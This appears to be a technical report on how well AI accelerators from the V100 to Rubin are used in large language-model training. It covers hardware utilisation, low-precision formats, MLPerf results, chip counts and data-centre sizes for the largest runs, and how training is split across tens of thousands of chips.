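The step runs faster on each new chip but uses a smaller share of the chip's peak speed. The same effect lowers the utilisation of a whole program. Suppose a program on a V100 spends 80% of its time multiplying matrices at full speed and 20% on steps that do almost no arithmetic and wait for data from memory. On an H100, the multiplication runs 7.9 times as fast and the other steps only 3.7 times as fast. The whole program runs 6.4 times as fast, but its utilisation falls from 80% to 65%.

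A chip with more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed is easier to keep busy. The H100 NVL, a version with a 16-bit peak of 835 TFLOP/s and 3,900 GB/s of bandwidth, needs only 214 operations per byte moved to reach that peak, according to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026). Blackwell Ultra needs about 310 at 16 bits, only slightly more than the standard H100. It needs 1,875 in its four-bit format, but each byte then holds two numbers instead of half of one. Per number moved, the requirement rises from about 590 operations on a standard H100 at 16 bits to about 940 on Blackwell Ultra at four bits.

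Software and hardware can both avoid some of this waiting. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, merged several small steps into one so that the chip did not have to write each intermediate result to memory and read it back. NVIDIA added a unit to the H100 that copies large blocks of data while the rest of the chip keeps calculating, so that the chip spends less time waiting for data.

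### Waiting for other chips, and restarts

Chips that train one model together have to combine their results before they adjust the parameters. In one test in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, a training step took 37.8 seconds on 280 A100s. With eight such groups working on separate data, it took 39.2 seconds, and MFU fell from 56.0% to 54.2%. The chips can avoid most of that loss by communicating while they calculate. A faulty chip can slow training far more, because thousands of others may have to wait for it at every step.

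Chips also sit idle when developers split a model into stages, each holding some of its layers, and pass data through them as on an assembly line. The last stage waits for the first data to arrive, and the first stage waits at the end of each batch for the others to finish. With *p* stages and a batch split into *m* pieces, the idle time equals (*p* − 1)/*m* of the working time. With eight stages and 32 pieces, the idle time is 7/32 of the working time, or 18% of the total time. Cutting the batch into more pieces reduces the idle time, but very small pieces make the matrix multiplications less efficient. Narayanan and colleagues note that, in bad cases, idle stages can waste as much as half the time.

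Failures stop the whole run. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, about one every three hours, and only 47 were planned. Automatic recovery handled nearly all the interruptions, and Meta still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training.

Published MFU figures often leave such losses out. If Meta's 41% describes only the time when training was making progress, utilisation over the whole run could have been as low as 37%. The lower figure is the right one for calculating training compute from run length, which includes the interruptions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model trained on B300s, a Blackwell Ultra product, had an MFU of 21% in steady operation and 18% when the average included the slow period after each restart.

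### Measured utilisation from the V100 to Blackwell Ultra

The table converts published results to useful TFLOP/s per chip, leaving out recomputed work where the source gives enough detail to do so. All percentages are shares of the chip's peak 16-bit speed.

| Model and year | Chips | Useful TFLOP/s per chip | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 8.3 billion parameters (2019) | 512 V100s | 29 | 23% |
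| Megatron-LM, 1 trillion parameters (2021) | 3,072 A100s | 122 | 39% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4s | 127 | 46% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters (2023) | 2,048 A100s | 154 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters (2024) | 16,384 H100s | about 400 | 41% |
| *Deep Ignorance* models (2025) | 128 H100s | 558 | 56% |
| Beam (2026) | B300s | 473 | 21% |

*Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) describes NVIDIA's software for training language models on many GPUs. A smaller model on a single V100 reached 39 TFLOP/s, or 30% of the chip's peak. The 512-chip run sustained 15,100 TFLOP/s in total, which is 76% of 512 times the single-chip speed and about 23% of the chips' combined peak. The run also recomputed the intermediate results of every layer. If the total includes this extra work, the MFU, which excludes it, was closer to 17%.

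In 2021, Narayanan and colleagues reported 163 TFLOP/s per chip, or 52% of peak. That figure includes recomputation, which brings the count to eight operations per parameter per token. Counting only the six needed without recomputation gives 122 TFLOP/s, or 39% of peak. The reported speed came from a test, from which they estimated that a complete run on 450 billion tokens would take 84 days.

Useful throughput per chip grew fourfold between the two Megatron-LM results, while peak throughput grew 2.5-fold from the V100 to the A100. Better software explains part of the difference. Larger models explain another part, because their larger matrices keep tensor cores busier. In the 2021 tests, the share of peak throughput achieved, counting recomputation, rose from 44% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 52% for one with a trillion. From the 2021 Megatron-LM result to Llama 3.1, useful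 throughput per chip rose 3.3-fold, about as much as peak throughput. Developers kept utilisation steady even though they used five times as many chips and each chip needed about 50% more operations per byte to reach its peak.

Small, carefully tuned runs get a larger share of the advertised speed. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts* reached 70.5% with a 13-billion-parameter model on 64 A100s and 59.6% with a 65-billion-parameter model, after an extensive search for the best way to divide the work. Epoch AI puts the normal range at 20% to 70% for machine learning, compared with 5% to 20% for common supercomputing tasks.

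Beam's result is close to the bottom of that range. Its B300s have a 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, 2.3 times that of the H100s that trained Llama 3.1, but did only about 1.2 times as much useful arithmetic per chip. The models differ too much for this to be a fair comparison of the chips. Beam activates only some of its parameters for each token, which tends to mean smaller matrices and more traffic between chips.

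### Low-precision training in practice

For training in eight- or four-bit arithmetic, a utilisation figure means little unless the reader knows which number format the peak is for. A run that gets 800 useful TFLOP/s from an H100 uses 81% of its 16-bit peak but only 40% of its FP8 peak. Measured against the 16-bit peak, utilisation can even exceed 100%. In *Quartet II* (2026), a study of training in NVIDIA's four-bit format NVFP4, a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, at 92% of the 16-bit peak. In NVFP4 it trained 1.85 times as fast, which would be 170% of the same peak.

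That speedup is well below the increase in peak throughput on Blackwell chips, which is at least fourfold when going from 16 bits to four. Operations that stayed in higher precision took up about 60% of the time in the faster run. If those operations took equally long in both runs, the ones that moved to NVFP4 ran about three times as fast. Larger models gain more from the change because they spend more of their time on matrix multiplication. *Quartet II* found speedups of 1.48 times at 3.3 billion parameters and 1.68 times at 11 billion.

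Some of the higher-precision work is deliberate, to stop rounding errors from damaging the model. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measured how much two such safeguards slowed the training of an eight-billion-parameter model on a GB200, an original Blackwell product. One safeguard kept 16 of 112 matrix operations in BF16, and the other mixed values together to spread out extreme ones. Without them, training ran 21% faster. The test processed only about 1,000 tokens per step, far fewer than a large run would, so the slowdown in a large run could be quite different.

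NVIDIA has nonetheless trained large models mostly in four bits, with little loss of quality. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes training in the four-bit NVFP4 format on up to 25 trillion tokens, with the most sensitive layers kept in higher precision. Prediction error, or loss, differed from that of BF16 training by less than 1% for a small model and less than 0.6% for a larger one. The larger model also did about equally well on test tasks in either format.

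While training *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA tried switching from its four-bit recipe to a more precise eight-bit format after 19 trillion tokens. The switch lowered the loss but did not improve accuracy on test tasks, so NVIDIA used the four-bit recipe throughout for the final model.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model whose training in NVFP4, a four-bit format, eventually diverged. NVIDIA restarted training from three saved checkpoints and ran each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16, a 16-bit format. The loss differed from that of the NVFP4 run by about 0.3% for the two earlier checkpoints and 0.03% for the last. Training also diverged in BF16, so the four-bit arithmetic probably wasn't the cause.

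### How much of the paper gain appears in MLPerf

Utilisation figures from different runs mix the effects of chips, models and software. MLPerf Training keeps the task the same by measuring how long a system takes to train a given model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. If a number format speeds up each step but the model then needs more steps, training time falls proportionally less than the time per step. Dividing the MLPerf speedup by the increase in peak throughput shows how well the newer chip turns its peak speed into faster training, compared with the older one.

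| Change of chip | Gain in peak throughput | Gain in MLPerf | MLPerf gain ÷ peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 3.2× at 16 bits, 6.3× from 16 bits to FP8 | roughly 2.7× | 84% or 42% |
| H100 to Blackwell Ultra | 7.6× from FP8 to NVFP4 | up to 4.2× | up to 55% |
| Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra | 1.5× in NVFP4 | up to 1.6× | up to 107% |
| Blackwell Ultra to Rubin | 2.3× in NVFP4 | 1.4× to 2× | 60% to 86% |

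The A100 comparison is the roughest because it combines two maxima that may come from different tasks. The 2.7 is the H100's 6.7-fold lead in Dally's slides divided by the 2.5-fold gain that A100s got from better software.

Blackwell Ultra chips achieved a 4.2-fold gain over Hopper chips in training a version of Llama 3.1 405B. That is more than the 2.5-fold gain in peak throughput at a fixed number format, but far less than the four-bit peak would suggest. The gain was nearly fivefold for adapting an existing 70-billion-parameter model, according to Particle News. The whole model fitted on one GPU, which NVIDIA says eliminated the communication needed to split it across several.

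Blackwell Ultra also beat the original Blackwell by slightly more than its higher peak four-bit speed implies. NVIDIA credits more memory and a higher power limit, as well as faster four-bit arithmetic, in *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, its account of the June 2026 round. The higher power limit lets the chip stay at its peak speed for longer.

The latest round, from November 2026, was the first to include Rubin. NVIDIA (2026) compares Rubin with Blackwell Ultra on seven tasks, using the same number of GPUs for both.

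| Task | Rubin's gain per GPU |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 2× |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 1.6× |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.6× |
| Llama 2, 70 billion, adapting a trained model | 1.5× |
| FLUX.1, image generation | 1.5× |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion, reinforcement learning | 1.4× |
| DLRMv4, recommendations | 1.4× |

The median speedup was 1.5×, about two-thirds of the 2.3-fold increase in peak throughput. The largest was on DeepSeek-V3, which 1,024 Rubin GPUs trained in 4.14 minutes, compared with 8.03 minutes for Blackwell Ultra. The two smallest were on reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating text, and recommendation models, which look up entries in very large tables. Both tasks involve a lot of work besides large matrix multiplications. Rubin's results will probably improve as its software matures. NVIDIA has already shortened the times on three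 tasks by rerunning them with newer software.

### Has utilisation risen over time?

Epoch AI has utilisation estimates for only 22 of the frontier models whose compute growth it studied. Among these, utilisation rose 1.1× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.0× to 1.2×, so the data are compatible with no growth. At the central rate, rising utilisation would account for about 7% of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI left it out of its main breakdown because the sample and the effect were small.

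Growth of 1.1× a year compounds to 1.6× over five years, while the compute of frontier models grows about 1,300-fold. The rise from 23% in NVIDIA's 2019 run to 41% in Meta's 2024 run was slightly faster, at about 1.12× a year, but most of it came before the end of 2021. The large runs since then show no steady increase.

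## How many chips do the largest training runs use?

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, probably used between 100,000 and 200,000 H100s, according to outside estimates. Developers have published exact counts for some smaller runs. These counts rose from 512 V100s for a Megatron-LM model in 2019 to 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, doubling about once a year. The largest data centres now hold several hundred thousand chips, though these may not all be used for the same model.

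### Disclosed and estimated runs

Few developers publish both the number of chips and the length of a run. When either is missing, dividing the run's training compute by the useful speed of one chip still gives their product, in chip-days. Splitting that total into chips and days requires other evidence, because 1,000 chips do as much in 60 days as 2,000 do in 30.

| Model | Chips | Run length | Training compute (FLOP) | Origin of the figures |
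|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 6,600 to 9,900 V100s | 2 weeks | 3 × 10^23 | Outside estimates, chip count calculated |
| Megatron-LM, 1 trillion parameters (2021) | 3,072 A100s | 84 days | 2.7 × 10^24 | NVIDIA's projection from a test |
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | 2,048 A100s | 21 days | 5.5 × 10^23 | Disclosed by Meta, compute calculated |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 15,000 to 31,000 A100s | 2 to 4 months | 2 × 10^25 | Outside estimate of compute, length assumed, chip count calculated |
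| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100s | 67 to 75 days | 3.8 × 10^25 | Chips and compute disclosed by Meta, length calculated |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 100,000 to 200,000 H100s | 51 to 102 days | 5 × 10^26 | Outside estimates, split between chips and days assumed |

OpenAI had a cluster of 10,000 GPUs at the time of GPT-3, but the run may not have used all of them. Epoch AI puts the run's length at two weeks. To perform the run's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, OpenAI would have needed about 6,600 V100s at 30% utilisation or 9,900 at 20%. Both rates are plausible for 2020, so the run could have used two-thirds of the cluster or nearly all of it. However, someone may have worked out the two-week figure by assuming 10,000 chips, which would make this calculation circular.

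LLaMA 65B used almost twice as much compute as GPT-3 on far fewer chips. An A100 has 2.5 times the peak throughput of a V100, Meta achieved close to half of that peak, and the run lasted a week longer than GPT-3's. A chip count is therefore a poor measure of a run's size unless the chip type and run length are also given.

GPT-4 came out only six months after the H100, so OpenAI almost certainly trained it on A100s. At 40% utilisation, GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.9 million A100-days, which is 31,000 chips for two months or 15,000 for four. The compute estimate is highly speculative, and the chip count is at least as uncertain.

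Llama 3.1 405B is much better documented. Its training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which 16,384 H100s can perform in 67 days at about 400 useful TFLOP/s per chip. Interruptions took up to a tenth of the time, which could have stretched the run to 75 days.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, enough to keep 100,000 chips busy for 102 days or 200,000 for 51. Epoch started from what was known about the training of Grok 3, the previous model, and assumed how much xAI had scaled up. The xAI statements behind the estimate are often vague. Dividing the estimated training compute of 5 × 10^26 FLOP by the chip-hours gives about 565 useful TFLOP/s per chip. That is 57% of an H100's 16-bit peak, which would be unusually good for such a large run, but only 29% of its FP8 peak. Either xAI did much of the training in eight bits or one of the two estimates is somewhat off.

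The table omits some claims about run size because they are too thinly documented. For example, Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible.

### Is Grok 4 still the largest run?

The Epoch AI summary that ranks Grok 4 first is partly out of date. It lists an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest data centre, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis has since overtaken it in computing power.

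A training run counts as "known" only if outsiders have something to base an estimate on. Epoch AI looks for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP among recent releases from leading labs, the top models in benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded open models. A developer that publishes nothing about its hardware could easily have trained a larger model than any on Epoch AI's list.

The growth trend suggests that somebody has done a larger training run than Grok 4's. If the largest runs had kept growing 5× a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the record in November 2026 would be about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, more than eight times Grok 4's total. The chips at Colossus 2 could finish such a run in three to four months if they all worked on it at 40% of their 16-bit peak.

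SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and filed for a stock market listing that spring. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 1 June, states that Colossus 2 is training the company's next models, including Grok 5, but gives no chip count or run length for them. Grok 4 is still the largest run with a public estimate, though probably not the largest anyone has carried out.

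### Installed chips and chips in use

Company announcements and satellite images show how many chips a site has, but not how many of them are used to train one model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed.

One reason for the gap is that the chips at a site may not be able to work together. Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters includes any large group of AI chips on one campus, but only some of these groups have the fast network that turns them into a single supercomputer, according to the *GPU Clusters Documentation*. Epoch AI's list of data centres is looser still, because as a rule of thumb it treats buildings less than 10 km apart as one data centre, and these "may or may not be networked together".

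Operators can also run many jobs side by side at one site or rent parts of it to different customers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 has three users: SpaceX's own AI division, its competitor Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, reached 200,000 chips in February 2025. From then until the start of July, when Grok 4 was almost ready, those chips could have supplied about 640 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 38% of that. xAI could have used the whole site for seven weeks or a little over a third of it for the entire period, and it may also have started before February. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has said that more than 230,000 GPUs were training Grok at the site, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk*. But Grok is a family of models, and work on it includes experiments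 and trial versions, so the statement does not show that one run used them all.

Companies have reasons not to use all their chips for a single training run. A run of record size ties up chips for months, and the company also needs those chips to serve customers and try out new ideas. A developer without one large enough site would have to link several, which Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes as less efficient. The article also argues that developers found cheaper ways to improve their models, such as further training for reasoning after the main run.

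The chips at a new site may also not be running yet. SemiAnalysis notes that GPUs become operational some time after the data centre does.

### Cluster sizes from 2019 to 2025

Pilz and colleagues have the longest systematic record of cluster sizes. They gathered public data on about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025, mainly from company announcements, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and Epoch AI's model database. Each system had chips suited to AI training and at least 1% of the peak speed of the leading system at the time. They then measured growth among the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten for 16-bit speed when they started up.

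In this group, the number of chips per system grew 1.6× a year (90% confidence interval: 1.5× to 1.8×). Peak throughput per chip also grew an estimated 1.6× a year, so total performance rose about 2.5× a year, doubling every nine months. Performance grew 2.7× a year for systems owned by companies and 1.9× for those owned by governments and universities.

The leading supercomputer in January 2019 was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 V100s. In March 2025 it was Colossus 1, with 200,000 chips, probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory). The number of chips grew 7.2-fold in just over six years, or 1.4× a year. Growth of 1.6× a year would have multiplied it by 18.

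The two rates differ because Summit was exceptionally large for its time. Pilz and colleagues found several systems from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, and say that including them would probably lower the growth rate. The 1.6× figure describes the top ten as a group, which caught up with and then passed the size of a few unusually large early systems. Those early systems also had a different purpose. Summit ran simulations and other research for many branches of science, so its 27,648 chips don't indicate the size of AI training runs in 2019.

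A footnote in the study lists Summit's 16-bit speed as 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times too high. Summit's 27,648 chips, at 125 TFLOP/s each, total 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The main text's claim that Colossus has over 50 times Summit's performance is consistent with the corrected figure, which gives a ratio of 57.

The study's main weakness is that its data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Google, for example, publishes very little about where it uses its TPUs. Governments are more open about their machines than companies are, and company systems grew faster. If the missing systems are mostly recent ones built by companies, the true growth rate is probably higher than 1.6×.

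Chip counts are also a poor guide to computing power when the chips differ. Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer from 2013, had 48,000 accelerators, far more than Summit. By January 2019 it was nevertheless too slow for the top ten.

### Single-site records since 2024

Epoch AI has tracked the largest sites since then. It measures their size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Each row below shows a new record size.

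| Date | Site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
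| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,112,000 |

Epoch AI calculates from the records up to May 2026 that the largest site's computing power has grown 3.3× a year, doubling every seven months. The rate is uncertain because there are so few data points. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, most of the resulting rates fell between 2.3× and 5.1×. It expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two sites of about 3.5 million H100-equivalents or more, one in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and one that Meta is building, should then bring the record back to the trend by early 2028.

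SpaceX is unusual in having disclosed how many chips it installed in Memphis. It brought the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1 online in 122 days. At Colossus 2, the first 110,000 GB200s took 91 days, and the next 110,000 chips, which were newer GB300s, took 64. Both types belong to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The company planned to add at least 220,000 more GB300s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) concludes from the cooling and power equipment visible in June 2026 that this expansion had taken place, bringing the site's total to about 440,000 chips.

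### What an H100-equivalent counts

Colossus 2 has 1.1 million H100-equivalents but only 440,000 chips, because each of its chips is much faster than H100. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the conversion:

**H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit throughput per chip ÷ 1,979 TFLOP/s**

The conversion to H100 equivalents divides a chip's peak eight-bit speed by the H100's FP8 peak without sparsity. A Blackwell chip reaches about 5,000 TFLOP/s at eight bits, so it counts as about 2.5 H100s, and 110,000 of them count as 278,000. The ratio is the same at 16 bits. Blackwell Ultra's faster four-bit arithmetic doesn't change the count, since the conversion always uses eight bits.

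Treating H100-equivalents as a count of chips greatly overstates how fast the number of chips in the largest clusters has grown. xAI's largest site had 100,000 H100s in September 2024. By June 2026, its largest site, Colossus 2, had 11 times the computing power but only 4.4 times as many chips, because it used Blackwell chips, which are about 2.5 times as powerful as H100s. For chips slower than the H100, the same mistake understates the number of chips. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, so a cluster of A100s has about three times as many chips as its size in H100-equivalents.

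Even the number of physical chips depends on what counts as one. NVIDIA uses the name GB200 for a module containing two GPUs, but companies that report a number of GB200s usually mean single GPUs. SpaceX's power figures suggest that it does too. Its first 110,000 GB200s have 210 megawatts, or 1.9 kilowatts each, which would be very little for a module with two Blackwell GPUs, since each H100 at Colossus 1 has 1.3 kilowatts. Each Blackwell GPU also consists of two pieces of silicon, or dies, each about the size of an H100's, so the 440,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 contain 880,000 dies.

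Epoch AI has published two figures for Colossus 2. Its dashboard of 5 November 2026 gives 1.5 million H100-equivalents, while its detailed page on the site and its ranking of data centres both give 1.1 million. The higher figure would require about 590,000 Blackwell chips, more than SpaceX's filing accounts for and more than the 550,000 in an earlier plan for the site. A comparison with Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia also supports the lower figure. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts that site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes this as 7% of Colossus 2, which implies just under 1.2 million for Colossus 2. The dashboard may include an expansion that the other pages still treat as a projection. Those pages project that the site will reach 1.8 million in early 2027.

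For most other sites, Epoch AI has no chip count to convert, so it estimates one. It measures the cooling equipment in satellite images, works out how much power the computers can draw, and divides that by the power needed for one chip and its share of the server. It often infers the type of chip too, based on what the owner has been buying. For record-setting sites, the institute expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true computing power. Its database covers about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though it has looked hardest for the largest sites.

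Summit can be converted in the same way, but using 16-bit speeds, because the V100's tensor cores do not support eight-bit arithmetic. Its 27,648 V100s come to about 3,500 H100-equivalents. In the seven and a half years from Summit to Colossus 2, the number of chips at the leading site rose 16-fold, while its computing power rose about 320-fold.

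## How are tens of thousands of chips made to train one model?

Llama 3.1 405B is far too big for a single H100, which has 80 GB of memory. Its parameters alone take up 810 GB at 16 bits each. Training also needs room for the optimiser state, the running averages kept for each parameter to smooth its adjustments. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, put the memory use of Adam, a common optimiser, at six times that of the parameters.

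Developers therefore divide both the model and the training text among many chips, which then have to exchange intermediate results. Inside a server of eight H100s, NVLink gives each GPU 900 GB/s of bandwidth, while the network between servers gives each GPU only about 100 GB/s (both figures count the two directions together), so a good layout keeps the heaviest traffic inside the server.

### Data parallelism and sharding

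In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and the program computes the gradient, which shows how the error would respond to a small change in each parameter. In data parallelism, several copies of the model, called replicas, each process a share of the batch. They then average their gradients so that all replicas make the same adjustment and stay identical.

Chips usually average their gradients through an exchange called an all-reduce. In the ring version, each of *N* chips cuts its gradient into *N* pieces and passes pieces to a neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After *N* − 1 rounds, each chip holds the full sum for one piece, and after another *N* − 1 rounds, every chip has the sums for all the pieces. Each chip receives 2(*N* − 1)/*N* numbers per parameter, which stays below two however many replicas there are. *Data movement limits to frontier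 model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that chips cannot average gradients with less traffic unless the network does some of the adding. However, the number of rounds grows with *N*, and each round adds a delay.

Plain data parallelism wastes memory because every replica stores the same optimiser state. Sharding that state across the chips removes the duplicates. Halfway through the all-reduce, each chip holds one finished piece of the gradient and needs only the optimiser state for that piece. It updates the matching parameters, and the second half of the exchange then distributes the new parameters instead of gradients, with about the same traffic as before.

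Fully sharded data parallelism also splits the parameters across chips. Each chip collects a layer's parameters from the others shortly before using them. It can fetch the next layer's parameters while it calculates the current layer, so it doesn't have to wait for them as long as the calculation takes longer than the fetching.

### Dividing the model itself

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs. Each GPU multiplies its part of a matrix by the data, and the GPUs add up their partial results before the model can continue. Llama 3.1 405B represents each token by 16,384 numbers, and its GPUs have to combine results of that size for every token in all 126 layers, on both the forward and the backward pass. Calculation often has to wait for this exchange, so developers usually keep tensor parallelism within one server, where NVLink connects the GPUs.

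Pipeline parallelism is the assembly-line split into stages of consecutive layers. GPUs pass results on only at the boundary between stages, so 16 stages need 15 transfers per token in each direction. The ordinary network can handle that. The drawback is the idle time at the start and end of each batch. With *p* stages and *m* micro-batches (the pieces of a batch), it equals (*p* − 1)/*m* of the working time, so its share of the total time is

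**(*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1)**

With 16 stages and 64 micro-batches, that is 15/79, or 19%.

Interleaving reduces the idle share by giving each group of GPUs several separate slices of the model instead of one continuous block. Data then goes round the pipeline several times, and later stages get work sooner. With four slices per group, the idle share in the example falls to 15/271, or 6%, but the number of transfers rises about fourfold. In another schedule, the GPUs first calculate the part of the backward pass that earlier stages need, and leave the rest for when they would otherwise be idle. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that this can eliminate the idle time with 2*p* − 1 or more micro-batches, but needs roughly twice as much memory as interleaving.

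Expert parallelism places the sub-networks, or experts, of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. At each layer that contains experts, a small routing network picks which ones will process a token, and the token's numbers are sent to the GPUs that hold them. The amount of data sent is modest if each token uses one expert. If it uses several, the GPUs must also combine the results, and this traffic may cross slow parts of the network because the choice of experts depends on the text. If one expert receives too many tokens, the other GPUs may have to wait for it, so developers train the router to spread tokens evenly.

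| Method | What each GPU or group holds | What the chips exchange | Usual link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A replica and a share of the batch | Gradients, once per step | Network, even between buildings |
| Full sharding | A slice of the parameters, gradients and optimiser state | Parameters layer by layer, and gradients | Network |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of each matrix | Partial results, in every layer | NVLink |
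| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Results at stage boundaries | Network |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens on their way to and from experts | NVLink where possible, otherwise network |

### How Meta laid out Llama 3.1 405B

Large runs combine these methods, as Narayanan and colleagues did on 3,072 A100s in 2021. For most of the training of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta used 16,384 GPUs in servers of eight. The eight GPUs in each server split each matrix between them (tensor parallelism). Sixteen servers formed a 16-stage pipeline that held one complete copy of the model, and 128 of these pipelines trained in parallel on different data (data parallelism), with a sharded optimiser state.

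Engineers divide the work among chips to suit the network. Meta's cluster connected GPUs at full speed within pods of 3,072, but the links between pods could carry only a seventh of the traffic that the GPUs could generate, so Meta used data parallelism, which tolerates delays best, across the longest distances.

A rough calculation shows that data parallelism put little load on the network in this layout. Each GPU held 1/128 of the model, or 3.2 billion parameters. If it received summed gradients at 32 bits and new parameters at 16 bits once per step, it received 19 GB per step, which would take about 0.4 seconds over a network link at full speed. A step on 16 million tokens took about six seconds, so the GPUs could do most of the exchange while they calculated.

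The pipeline was harder to keep busy. Each of the 128 pipelines received only 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. Processing them as 16 micro-batches in a simple schedule would have left the GPUs idle for 15/31 of the time, or 48%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes an interleaved schedule, which would reduce the idle share to about 10% if, for example, each stage held eight one-layer slices. Meta also gave the first and last stages one layer fewer than the others because they had to handle the model's input and output as well.

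For the final phase on sequences of 131,072 tokens, Meta added context parallelism, which split each sequence 16 ways across GPUs, and cut the number of data-parallel groups from 128 to eight. Speed per GPU fell only from 400 to 380 TFLOP/s.

### Why a bigger batch eventually stops helping

The simplest way to use more chips is to add replicas of the model and enlarge the batch so that each replica has as much work as before. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient because it averages over more text. At first, doubling the batch halves the number of steps, so twice the chips finish the run in half the time. The gain shrinks around the critical batch size, where the gradient is already accurate.

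Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018. If *B* is the batch size and *B*c the critical batch size, a step achieves 1/(1 + *B*c/*B*) of the improvement that an infinitely large batch would bring. The number of steps is then proportional to 1 + *B*c/*B*, and the total number of tokens to *B* + *B*c. If a developer already training at the critical size doubles both the batch and the number of chips, the run needs 25% fewer steps and takes 25% less time. However, it needs 50% more tokens, and therefore 50% more compute, to reach the same result. Even an unlimited number of replicas could not cut the number of steps by more than half.

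The alternative is to keep the batch fixed and divide it among more chips. Each chip then has less to calculate but almost as much to communicate. The effect was mild when Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs with the same batch. The number of sequences per replica fell from 32 to 16 and speed per GPU from 430 to 400 TFLOP/s, so doubling the chips made training 1.86 times as fast. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) reports a more extreme test, in which the number of H100s sharing a batch of 32 sequences rose from 16 to 256. Utilisation fell from 40% to less than 15%, so 16 times as many GPUs worked at most six times as fast.

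How far developers can go depends on how fast the critical batch size grows, and estimates differ. *Power Lines* (2025) quotes a formula from earlier work, 22.91 × *D*^0.47, where *D* is the number of training tokens. For a run as long as Llama 3.1 405B's, it gives a critical batch size of about 36 million tokens, twice the largest batch Meta used. But the formula comes from a model with only 302 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume slower growth, by a factor of 1.5 for every tenfold increase in training compute, while DeepSeek's researchers found a factor of about 2.1.

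Either way, the batch grows more slowly than the training text. If the developer enlarges the model and the text by the same factor, the same tenfold increase in compute makes the text about 3.2 times as long, so the number of steps rises by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. To finish in the same time, a cluster must complete each step faster even though the model is larger.

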